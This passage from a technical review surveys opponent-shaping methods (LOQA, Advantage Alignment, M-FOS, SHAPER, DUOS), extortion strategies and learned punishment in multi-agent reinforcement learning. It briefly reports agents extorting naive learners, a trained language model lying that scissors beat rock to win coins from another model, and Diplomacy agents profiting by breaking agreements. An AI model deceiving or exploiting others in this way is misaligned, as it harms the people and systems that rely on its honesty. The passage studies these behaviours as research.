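In the gift example, giving is worth 3r − 1 more to agent 2 than not giving. A partner of this kind would give with probability 0.27 at r = 0, 0.62 at r = 0.5 and 0.88 at r = 1, and agent 1's payoff would rise from 0.31 to 1.31 and then 1.76. Reciprocity raises agent 1's payoff directly, with no learning step and no η in the calculation. But the agent needs the partner's action values or its own estimate of them. Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA agents for the Coin Game in two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight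 hours for POLA. They trained each agent against copies of itself and against stored earlier versions, and agents without either feature cooperated less with each other and were easier to exploit.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. The advantage of a move, A = Q − V, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average from that state, and a policy-gradient learner makes moves with positive advantages more likely. An Advantage Alignment agent replaces its own advantage A¹ at time t with

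$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Bigr)A^2_t,$$

where A² is the partner's advantage and β sets how closely the partner's actions follow their values. (The paper prints the sum once with k < t and once with k ≤ t. The derivation gives the first, and a later paper from the same group uses it.)

The product comes from the timing. If the partner took an action at time k that helped the agent, the agent gains if the partner learns to value that action more highly. The agent can bring this about by benefiting the partner later, at time t, because later rewards count towards the value of the earlier action. If the partner's earlier action was harmful, benefiting the partner at time t would make it value the harmful action more highly.

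| The agent's recent advantages | Effect of its current move on the partner | The added term makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| positive | good | more likely |
| positive | bad | less likely |
| negative | good | less likely |
| negative | bad | more likely |

The last two rows describe punishment. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to language models, explains that when the agent's past advantages are mostly negative, the term opposes the update that would raise the partner's return. Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1, and a favour has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for the partner. If the agent's advantages in the last two rounds were +1 each, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 1.5 = 1.81, and the agent learns to do the favour. If they were −1 each, the modified advantage is −2.81, and the agent learns to refuse much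 faster than it would from its own advantage of −0.5 alone.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA and LOQA contain shaping terms of the same product form. The LOLA result relies on an assumption about how the opponent's policy is encoded, and the LOQA result holds up to a scaling factor. They also prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so the method won't push agents away from one. This is true of mutual defection as well as mutual tit-for-tat, so whether the agents end up cooperating depends on what happens before they reach an equilibrium.

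In a follow-up, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) suggest that a side effect of training helps at this stage. They note that while a policy is improving, the agent's estimate of its own value lags behind its actual returns, so its measured advantages are positive on average. The sum of these advantages over past rounds is then positive even if the partner did nothing to earn it, and the agent learns to benefit its partner much as if it were maximising the sum of both rewards. The bias fades as the estimate catches up. If this argument is right, some of the method's early cooperation comes from temporary generosity rather than the threat of punishment, and the only way to tell whether that threat has taken over is to look at how the agents respond to defection later in training.

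### Testing whether the agents punish

Most of these experiments pair learners with copies of themselves, so they provide little evidence about punishment. The table lists more direct evidence, including tests against programs that do not learn.

| Method | Learned play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | Fixed opponents in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | close to tit-for-tat with a table of probabilities; often always-defect with networks | always-defect, in the POLA experiments |
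| Stable Opponent Shaping | mutual cooperation at medium look-ahead rates | learning partners only |
| COLA | noisy conditional cooperation at high look-ahead rates | learning partners only |
| POLA | cooperation with copies, defection against defectors | always-defect |
| LOQA | close to tit-for-tat | always-defect and always-cooperate |
| Advantage Alignment | close to tit-for-tat | always-defect and always-cooperate |

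Zhao and colleagues gave POLA agents recurrent networks that could process the whole history of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The trained agents nearly always cooperated with each other and defected with high probability against an opponent that always defected. In a 3 × 3 Coin Game, they scored close to the cooperative maximum of a third of a point per step when playing each other. Against a program that always took the shortest path to the next coin, they scored close to 0, which is about the best an agent can do against it. LOLA agents in the same Coin Game soon learned to always defect. This conflicts with Foerster and colleagues' finding that 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but the set-ups differ, and Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly.

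In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against the defector, they averaged −0.05, compared with −0.03 for POLA agents. Advantage Alignment agents performed similarly and also cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated, although they could have exploited it without consequences. A tit-for-tat player would do the same, but an agent that had learned the best reply to each opponent would have taken every coin.

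An agent that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against a fixed defector is neither cooperating nor defecting unconditionally. These results don't show that it punishes a departure from established cooperation, because the fixed defector never cooperates. An agent that settled on a fixed response based on the opening moves would pass both tests, and a partner could exploit it by cooperating for ten rounds and defecting from then on. The repeated prisoner's dilemma offers better evidence because experimenters can measure how often an agent cooperates after each possible outcome of the last round. In those measurements, LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents retaliate after a single defection, and Advantage Alignment agents do so consistently over ten training runs.

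None of this is as demanding a test as training a new selfish learner against the frozen agent, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did with amTFT. LOLA's results against independent learners come closest, but the LOLA agent was still learning too. Aghajohari and colleagues also observed that once their LOQA agents were always cooperating, further training made them less likely to retaliate after a defection.

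## Shaping over many learning steps and the route through extortion

LOLA and its successors look one or a few learning steps ahead and need some model of how the partner learns. A second family of methods treats the partner's whole learning process as part of the environment. The agent plays a long series of episodes against a partner that updates its policy after each one, and the agent learns to maximise its total payoff over the series. If retaliating in episode 3 makes the partner cooperate more in episode 10, the agent's return includes that benefit, so ordinary reinforcement learning can discover it.

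Papers call such a series a trial, a lifetime or a meta-episode. Over a trial of M episodes, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_1\bigl(\theta_1^{(m)},\theta_2^{(m)}\bigr), \qquad \theta_2^{(m+1)} = L\bigl(\theta_1^{(m)},\theta_2^{(m)}\bigr),$$

where L is the partner's learning rule. The agent doesn't have to know L, because it can observe the effects of L on the partner's behaviour. The partner is usually an independent, or naive, learner.

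### What the agents observe and optimise

Christopher Lu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes an M-FOS agent as having an inner part that plays the game and an outer part that sets the inner part's policy between episodes. According to a comparison of methods in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), M-FOS observes both players' current policies in repeated matrix games, but only the board and both players' rewards in the Coin Game.

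SHAPER, which Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, merges the two parts into one recurrent network that takes only its own observations as input. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next, so it can hold both recent play and how the partner has changed during the trial. They trained it with evolution strategies, in which many slightly altered copies of a network play and the weights move towards those of the copies that earned more reward.

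Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, kept the single network but trained it with a policy gradient. They had to solve a problem of credit. A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and updates once from all of them, so a single retaliation has only a small effect on the update. But the updated policy then plays in all B games. Their method therefore credits a move in game b with

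$$\frac{1}{B}\Bigl[\,R^{\,b}_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R^{\,b'}_{\text{later}}\Bigr],$$

where R_now is the agent's remaining reward in the current episode of that game and R_later is its reward in all later episodes of a game.

Suppose there are 16 games. An agent that retaliates loses 1 point now but changes its partner's policy, which earns the agent 0.1 points later in each game. The total is −1 + 16 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the agent learns to retaliate. If it counted later rewards from the same game only, the total would be −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and it would learn not to retaliate. According to Meulemans and colleagues, M-FOS also gives the current episode too much weight.

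In their prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way against naive learners earned considerably more than M-FOS agents did. They first led the learner to cooperate and then exploited it towards the end of the trial, whereas M-FOS agents defected from the start. The late exploitation resembles the last-round problem in finitely repeated games, since an agent gains little from influencing a partner that has few updates left.

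The method also worked in CleanUp-Lite, the two-player river-cleaning game. The trained agents got naive learners to zap less and do more of the cleaning. The learners did most of it but still earned more than with agents trained by the other methods.

### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix how the two divide the gains from cooperation, whatever the other does. For example, suppose the payoffs are 5, 4, 1 and 0, so that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 4. Suppose also that agent 1 cooperates half the time after agent 2 cooperates, and never after agent 2 defects.

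If agent 2 cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, agent 1 cooperates in about y/2 of them. Compared with mutual defection, agent 1 gains 4y − y/2 = 3.5y per round and agent 2 gains 4(y/2) − y = y, so agent 1 gains 3.5 times as much as agent 2 whatever y is. Agent 2 does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2 per round while agent 1 earns 4.5. If agent 2 never cooperates, it earns only 1 per round.

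This policy is an example of a zero-determinant strategy, a class that takes its name from a determinant in Press and Dyson's proof. In the notation used for memory-one policies, an extortion policy satisfies

$$(x_{CC}-1,\; x_{CD}-1,\; x_{DC},\; x_{DD}) = \kappa\,\bigl[(r_1-1)-\chi\,(r_2-1)\bigr],$$

where r₁ = (4, 0, 5, 1) and r₂ = (4, 5, 0, 1) are the two players' rewards after each outcome, χ is the ratio of their gains and κ is a positive scale factor. Each entry on the left is the expected change in agent 1's cooperation from one round to the next. These changes average out to zero over a long game, since a rate between 0 and 1 can't rise or fall for ever. The right side must then average to zero too, so the long-run payoffs satisfy v₁ − 1 = χ(v₂ − 1).

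The example has χ = 3.5 and κ = 1/15. The same formula gives tit-for-tat when χ = 1 and κ = 1/5. Both strategies make cooperation the best reply for a sufficiently patient partner, but extortion gives the partner less in return, so it requires more patience. A partner that defects against this extorter gains 1 now and loses 0.5 × 4γ a round later, so deterrence requires γ ≥ 0.5, compared with 0.25 for tit-for-tat.

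There is also a limit to what an extorter can take. If agent 1 cooperated less than a quarter of the time after cooperation, agent 2 would do better to defect. A partner that gives its best reply therefore never earns less than 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

### How two extorters might come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues argue that extortion is a stage on the way to cooperation. They base the argument on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients and 32 random seeds, and it has three steps:

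1. An agent that takes its partner's learning into account learns to extort naive learners, even if it begins by always defecting.
2. When two agents that have learned to extort are then trained against each other, both become cooperative.
3. A mixed group, with naive learners and learning-aware agents all training against one another, supplies both pressures at once and reaches cooperation.

The extorter in the example shows why the second step is plausible. Two copies of it soon stop cooperating and earn about 1 each, but either would earn 2 by always cooperating. Each copy's probability of cooperating is 0.5 higher after the other cooperates than after the other defects. This is well above the difference of about 0.26 (at γ = 0.96) at which an independent learner's gradient starts to favour cooperation, so each copy pushes the other to cooperate more.

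The same gradient raises cooperation after every outcome, including after the partner defects. On its own, it would make both agents more forgiving, and the gap that made cooperation worthwhile could shrink below 0.26. Naive learners in the group counteract this, because an agent earns more from them by keeping its cooperation conditional. In the mixed group, always defecting was no longer an equilibrium.

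A group of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. These agents update their policies only after a whole trial, so none of them sees another learn or gets evidence that a threat can change a partner's behavior. Meulemans and colleagues use the same two pressures to explain why LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few steps ahead but try to extort each other when they look many steps ahead.

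They also reported cooperation in mixed groups of agents with recurrent networks, without exact gradients. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce this, rebuilding the method from the paper because no code was available. Their version extorted naive learners as reported, but in a mixed group its recovery score was 0.035, below the pass mark of 0.5 they had set. The fault may lie in the reconstruction. Even so, the first step of the argument has independent support, while the third has none outside the exact-gradient setting.

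### In-context learners as the ones to be extorted

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, including Meulemans (2026), argue that one agent can both learn fast and watch other fast learners, roles that aren't split between separate agents in a real population. A recurrent network can work out whom it is facing during a game and adapt without changing its weights. This in-context learning makes it something like a naive learner within each game, while its weights separately adjust to how others adapt.

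They trained agents on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed memory-one players, whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two algorithms, over 10 random seeds. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the whole course of play, simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts the agent's choices towards actions that do better in simulation.

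Random players give an agent little reason to cooperate. In this game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so a patient agent should cooperate only if doing so raises the partner's chance of cooperating by at least a half. About one in eight partners meets this condition if partners react only to the agent's last move and their probabilities of cooperating after each of the two moves are random. Defection is therefore usually the best choice, and an agent gains from finding out early whether its partner responds at all.

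Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection:

- With no random players, the agents trained only against each other.
- With labelled partners, the agents received the exact policy of each random player, or a blank label for a learning agent.

The second result is more informative because partners were as varied as before, but the agents no longer had to infer anything. One explanation is that the label let an agent learn a separate policy for other learners, which returned it to the situation created by the first change. The effect of the first change is harder to isolate for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also replaced that algorithm's pretraining data, switching from 200,000 games between random memory-one players to games of random moves. A2C, which had no pretraining, also ended in defection.

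They then tested the steps of the argument separately. An agent trained only against random players learned to adapt within a game to each of several fixed strategies. When they froze that agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to take the larger share. With PPI, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 that two cooperators get. With A2C, it earned about 1.25 through an irregular pattern of play that Weis and colleagues call a complex adversarial strategy.

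Pairs of PPI extorters trained against each other came to cooperate. Pairs of A2C extorters did so at first, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. So the second step of the argument held reliably only for PPI, the algorithm designed for the study, although A2C agents did cooperate when training included random players throughout. Weis and colleagues measured rewards and cooperation rates, but they did not force one of two cooperating agents to defect, which would show directly whether the other punishes defection.

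### DUOS, a discovered update rule

The methods described so far produce an agent that shapes its partner. Lee and colleagues instead trained a learning rule, called Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS). The agent starts each trial with a random policy and uses the rule to improve it.

After every match of 20 rounds, the rule receives a short summary for each of five situations (the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round). Each summary gives how often the situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it, and the agent's probability of cooperating and average reward. The rule also takes the agent's payoff table as input and keeps a memory between matches. It outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's cooperation in each situation. During play, it has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

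Training rewarded the rule for its payoff over trials of 100 matches. At first, trials against a copy of the rule had 40% of the weight, those against naive learners had 40%, and those against opponents that almost always cooperated and opponents that almost always defected had 10% each. Lee and colleagues then added exploiters in six rounds. In each round, they trained a new network to earn as much as it could against the current rule, letting it see DUOS's policy before every match, and then added it to the training opponents.

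This made the rule much harder to exploit in matching pennies, where a fresh exploiter's advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma the advantage fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a change well within the margin of error.

DUOS then played a tournament against earlier methods, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and trials of 50 matches. Selected results, in payoff per round, were:

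| Opponent | DUOS earned | Opponent earned |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |

DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings but had the highest average payoff, 2.18, ahead of LOLA at 1.96, SHAPER at 1.94 and M-FOS at 1.91. It would still have come first if the naive learner had been excluded. M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners, earned 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, not far above the payoff for mutual defection. Two extorters therefore have to keep training against each other in order to cooperate.

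Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of their comparison because most of their attempts to reproduce those methods' published prisoner's dilemma policies failed. DUOS had the best average normalised score across five games, but it came third in Chicken and the Coin Game and fifth in Stag Hunt. In the Coin Game, its rule did no shaping and amounted to an ordinary policy gradient.

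In Chicken, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. It did not swerve for M-FOS, and they crashed often, so DUOS received 0.11 per round and M-FOS 0.30. A rule trained on Chicken gave way and received 0.98, while M-FOS received nearly 3.9. The prisoner's dilemma rule was far less exploitable, at 0.020 compared with 0.885 for the rule trained on Chicken, but it lost reward in every match against an opponent that also did not yield.

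#### Self-interest in training

Training gave DUOS a reason to cooperate with copies of itself that doesn't depend on reciprocity, although the result looks like reciprocity between selfish agents. In self-play, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two copies' payoffs. That average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. A copy that switches from defection to cooperation always raises the average, even in a single round, so there is no dilemma and neither copy has to be threatened into cooperating.

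The stated reason for averaging credit across the two copies is that both run the same rule in a symmetric game. Changing the rule changes both copies, so the average correctly estimates what one copy would gain. A designer who supplies every agent could reason this way. But an agent that can change only its own behaviour would gain by defecting while the other copy cooperates, and the averaged credit doesn't show that gain.

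M-FOS provides better evidence that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate. In Lu and colleagues' training schedule, each agent trains on its own reward, first against naive learners and then increasingly against a second M-FOS agent. When Lee and colleagues followed this schedule in the prisoner's dilemma, the pair averaged 2.99 out of a possible 3. This fits the argument that extortion comes first and cooperation follows, although each agent had access to the other's policy. In the Coin Game, only one of Lee and colleagues' three runs with the original code reached their threshold for a successful reproduction.

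#### A moving target

DUOS got naive learners to cooperate by continually changing its policy, so this wasn't a standing threat either. By the end of a trial, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues reran the trials with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's payoff in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37. The final policy alone gave the learner little reason to cooperate, though a policy from earlier in the trial might have deterred defection better.

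Over the whole trial the learner averaged 0.90, less than it would have earned if both had always defected. DUOS can push a gradient learner this low because the learner keeps adjusting to the policy it has just faced and doesn't reach the best reply. An extorter in Press and Dyson's sense can't do this to a partner that gives its best reply.

### Language models

Reinforcement learning can make language models selfish, as it does small networks trained from scratch, even though language models begin with some inclination to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three games, and training each model on its own reward led to greedy play in every game and every model family. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then divide coins, each worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. Each player knows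 only its own hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand gets the higher value. The trained models reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins.

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted M-FOS and SHAPER to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. The shaping model's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome in the trial, which replaces a recurrent memory. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updates after each episode, and the shaper only at the end of the trial. Both are copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and give each move as a single token.

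| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The prisoner's dilemma here has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. An extorter that left its opponent no worse off than under mutual defection could earn at most 3.67, so the shaper's score of 3.96 goes beyond extortion. The shaper defected in nearly every round, and its opponent kept cooperating even though the opponent could have earned at least 1 by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, then reduced it further. It needed to cooperate for longer with opponents that started out less cooperative.

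Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that the extra information in the prompt wasn't responsible. A naive learner given a count of outcomes within each episode still ended in mutual defection. The scores come from 100 games played between each trained pair after training, so they don't show how long the opponent would have tolerated this treatment if it had kept learning.

### Reciprocity or exploitation

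The same training method can produce exploitation or cooperation, depending partly on the shaper's own payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6 and left the other payoffs unchanged, so the opponent could still gain by defecting. Two naive learners with these payoffs again ended up defecting, but a shaper and its opponent cooperated, earning 5.88 and 2.86 respectively. So the higher reward wasn't enough to produce cooperation without shaping, and shaping under the original payoffs had led to exploitation.

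They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In equilibrium, the shaper then cooperates while its opponent defects. The pair earns 4 in total when only the shaper cooperates and 2 when both defect, so retaliating would lower the shaper's reward. With the reward of 6 for mutual cooperation, the shaper still gets 0 when exploited and 1 when it defects back, so it has a reason to punish.

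The partner's ability to resist also matters. Advantage Alignment produced mostly reciprocal play in language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports results for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters in Trust-and-Split:

| Pair | First player earned | Second player earned |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and aligned | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
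| Aligned and unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The cooperators in this table are models trained on the sum of both players' rewards. The aligned agents lost little to greedy agents and shared fairly evenly with each other, but they took more than half from partners that never retaliated. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, however, they cooperated with unconditional cooperators.

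The same study trained a new selfish learner against a frozen agent, a demanding test of deterrence that the small-network experiments with Advantage Alignment had lacked. The learner couldn't exploit the aligned agents and came to cooperate with them. A selfish learner did profit against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and gave up the coins. The aligned agents' deterrence therefore works with a fixed policy, whereas DUOS lost its influence over naive learners once its final policy was frozen.

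This reciprocity depended on the conditions of training. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, as did all runs without the shaping term. In a second bargaining game, the agents also became greedy if they trained only against their latest version instead of a store of earlier ones. When the method was applied to another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down. Training also requires information about how well each agent's partner is doing at every step, so two companies whose agents compete would have to share their rewards during training to use the method as it stands. The finished agents don't need this information.

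## Punishment among more than two learners

Withdrawing cooperation in a two-player game hurts only the other player, but in a larger group, an agent that does this to punish a defector also hurts the players who kept cooperating. The agent also has to work out who defected, and if punishing reduces its own reward, it has an incentive to leave the punishing to others.

When more than two players interact, withholding cooperation to punish a defector can also hurt bystanders. In a five-player game where each player can contribute 1 and every contribution pays 0.6 to each of the five, everyone earns 2 if all contribute. A player who holds back gains 0.4. If one contributor retaliates by holding back for a round, the defector loses 0.6, but so does each of the three bystanders. They may mistake the retaliation for a new defection and retaliate in turn. Similarly, a price cut meant to punish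 a rival for undercutting hurts every other rival too.

A fine can single out a defector, but someone has to pay to impose it. Suppose that fining costs the punisher 1 and makes the defector contribute for one more round. The four other players gain 2.4 in total, but each gains only 0.6, so none will pay. If the fine works for three rounds, each gains 1.8 and paying becomes worthwhile, but a player still ends up 1 better off if another pays. Economists call this second-order free-riding. Independent learners also get no credit for what a fine teaches the defector, so they learn only that fining is costly unless the defector already responds to fines within the game.

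In each of the main experiments with groups, the designers supplied a motive to punish, a rule about what to punish, or the punishment itself, rather than leaving all three to selfish learners.

### Envy as a motive

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave groups of five agents a beam that reduces its user's reward by 1 and its target's by 50. The agents played Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, which requires them to work for the group, and Harvest, which requires them to limit how fast they pick apples. An apple is worth 1 in both games. In Harvest, an apple grows back with probability 0.05 per step if at least three others remain nearby, with probability 0.005 if only one does, and never if none does. A group that picks too fast strips the orchard for the rest of the episode.

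To confirm that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues extended the two-player definition to N players. Let R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when ℓ players cooperate. If ℓ other players cooperate, a player receives on average R_c(ℓ + 1) by cooperating and R_d(ℓ) by defecting. The conditions are much the same as for two players, but fear now means that defecting yields more when few others cooperate, and greed means that it yields more when many do. The researchers measured the two curves by training agents in altered versions of the games, for instance with some agents unable to clean.

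Ordinary selfish learners had the fining beam too, and did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents wanted, using a model of human fairness that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. Agent i learns from the adjusted reward

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_i-e_j,0),$$

where r is the reward from the game and e is a running total of recent rewards in which older ones count for less. The α term penalises the agent for being behind others, a simple form of envy. The β term penalises it for being ahead, a form of guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

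With α = 5 and five players, an agent loses 1.25 per step for every point by which another agent is ahead. If one neighbour is 8 points ahead, the agent loses 10 per step. A fine closes the gap at once, because it takes 50 from the neighbour's total and only 1 from the agent's own. The envious agent therefore has a private reason to punish in a way that benefits the whole group.

In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to make the group harvest sustainably. Guilt helped only a little there, even when all five agents had it. In Cleanup, envy and fines did not help, but guilt did. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to do most of the cleaning, and punishment was unnecessary. According to Hughes and colleagues, an agent fined while over-harvesting learns what to stop doing, but fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. When they delayed the envy signal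 in Harvest so that it no longer coincided with over-harvesting, effective policing did not develop.

The agents learned when to fine and whom, but the designers built in the motive for fining. That motive is to fine whoever is ahead in reward, so it enforces restraint only as long as the greedy agents are the ones ahead. Each fine destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide, and in Harvest the groups lost a large part of their gains to fines. The agents must also see everyone's recent rewards, which competitors would rarely reveal.

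### Learning the group's rules

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce and obey rules written by the designers. The agents forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous, but the illness comes so late that agents have trouble connecting it with the berry. When eating the poisonous berry was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it, agents learned to avoid the berry better because punishment came sooner than illness.

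Köster and colleagues then made a harmless berry taboo as well. This pointless rule raised overall returns further, with the better outcomes appearing in the middle stages of learning. They suggest that the extra rule gives agents more practice. Agents that punish violations of any rule get better at recognising and hitting offenders, and agents that get punished learn to avoid what provokes it. When a rule is effective, violations become rare and agents have fewer chances to learn enforcement. A second rule can provide some of those chances. The result concerns how fast agents learn enforcement under a given set of rules, and doesn't show a group choosing its rules.

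In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents also have to learn what to punish. Each agent observes every opportunity that anyone in the group has to zap another agent, and whether they take it. It uses these records to train a classifier network to predict, from a single image of the scene, whether the group would punish the agent in view. The learning agent then receives a bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts punishment and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't. Unlike Hughes and colleagues' agents, it doesn't need access to other agents' rewards.

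One of their two games was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the group concentrates on cleaning one kind, so the agents must agree on which kind to clean and share the work. The bonus was 1, the same as for an apple, and the penalty was 2. An agent that does not punish gets neither. The design avoids second-order free-riding because agents that fail to punish miss the bonus, even though nobody punishes them for it.

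The other game, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and berries of three colours. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster that colour grows, so all the agents gain from settling on one colour. But half of them get double reward from red berries and half from green, so the best colour differs between the two groups. Each agent also has an incentive to eat rather than plant.

Both games make offenders easy to identify. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and turns grey after eating without working. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps removes it for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

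Vinitsky and colleagues ran 20 training runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. In both, agents with the classifier concentrated more on one colour or one kind of pollution than selfish learners did, and earned more on average, even after subtracting the harm from zaps. They zapped about as often as selfish learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the benefit must have come from a change in who was hit. Selfish agents could already use the beam to compete for food, as in Gathering.

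Vinitsky and colleagues checked whether these zaps supported the group's choice by comparing how likely agents of each colour were to be hit. Grey agents and those planting the second most common colour were more likely to be hit than agents planting the dominant one. This is what one would expect if the group punishes departures from an established path of play, but the evidence comes from observed play, not from making an agent deviate.

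The classifier amplifies whatever the group happens to punish early on, which can lead to a bad outcome. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If enough agents plant blue at first and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn to label blue as approved and the agents enforce it.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through, after 50 million steps in the cleaning game. In runs where the classifiers kept learning, the group's return rose sharply and then fell, and they could not establish why. One possibility is that once free-riding became rare, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as punishable. Another is that agents kept zapping at random while exploring, and since most of the agents they hit were by then cooperators, the classifiers learned to recommend punishing cooperators.

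Two other changes hurt performance less. Agents that learned only from zaps they saw themselves did better than selfish learners but worse than agents with the public record. Setting both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, lowered the return a little.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

An agreement makes a defector easier to identify because it specifies what each side was supposed to do. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies agreements in a seven-player game of conquest. Players need each other's support to take territory. They negotiate before each round and then all move at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their word.

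To build their agents, Kramár and colleagues froze networks that earlier researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play without communication, then added a procedure for making agreements between pairs of players. An agent simulates how the next turn might go under various agreements and looks for one that is a good improvement for both players over having no agreement. The simpler protocol only lets two players agree not to attack each other, while the other lets them agree on exactly what each will do next turn.

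When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 1.56 times as often as agents that couldn't under the first protocol, and up to 2.49 times as often under the second. When agreements were not binding, even agents with a simple method for breaking them won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them. In a seven-player game that always has a single winner, a player who wins three times as often as each of the others wins a third of the games.

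Kramár and colleagues then programmed agents to retaliate against players that broke agreements. Once most players did so, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their agreements. The researchers also tested a more capable deviator, whose behaviour they optimised against a population of these retaliators. It did best by breaking agreements very rarely, so the sanctions deterred it most of the time, but it still won slightly more often than the agents that punished it.

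This small advantage affects whether the punishers would last. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of retaliators isn't completely stable if its members can learn, because retaliation harms the retaliator when others do break agreements. Diplomacy is also a competitive game, so when two players use their armies against each other, the other five benefit. Each player would therefore like someone else to punish breaches. The agents in the experiments couldn't leave punishment to others, because Kramár and colleagues had programmed them to retaliate.

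### Reciprocity around a loop

Tit-for-tat requires that the player who receives help can return it. This is impossible if A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A. All four gain if everyone helps, but B cannot repay or punish A. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, call such a game a circular sequential social dilemma and propose a form of tit-for-tat that follows chains of help.

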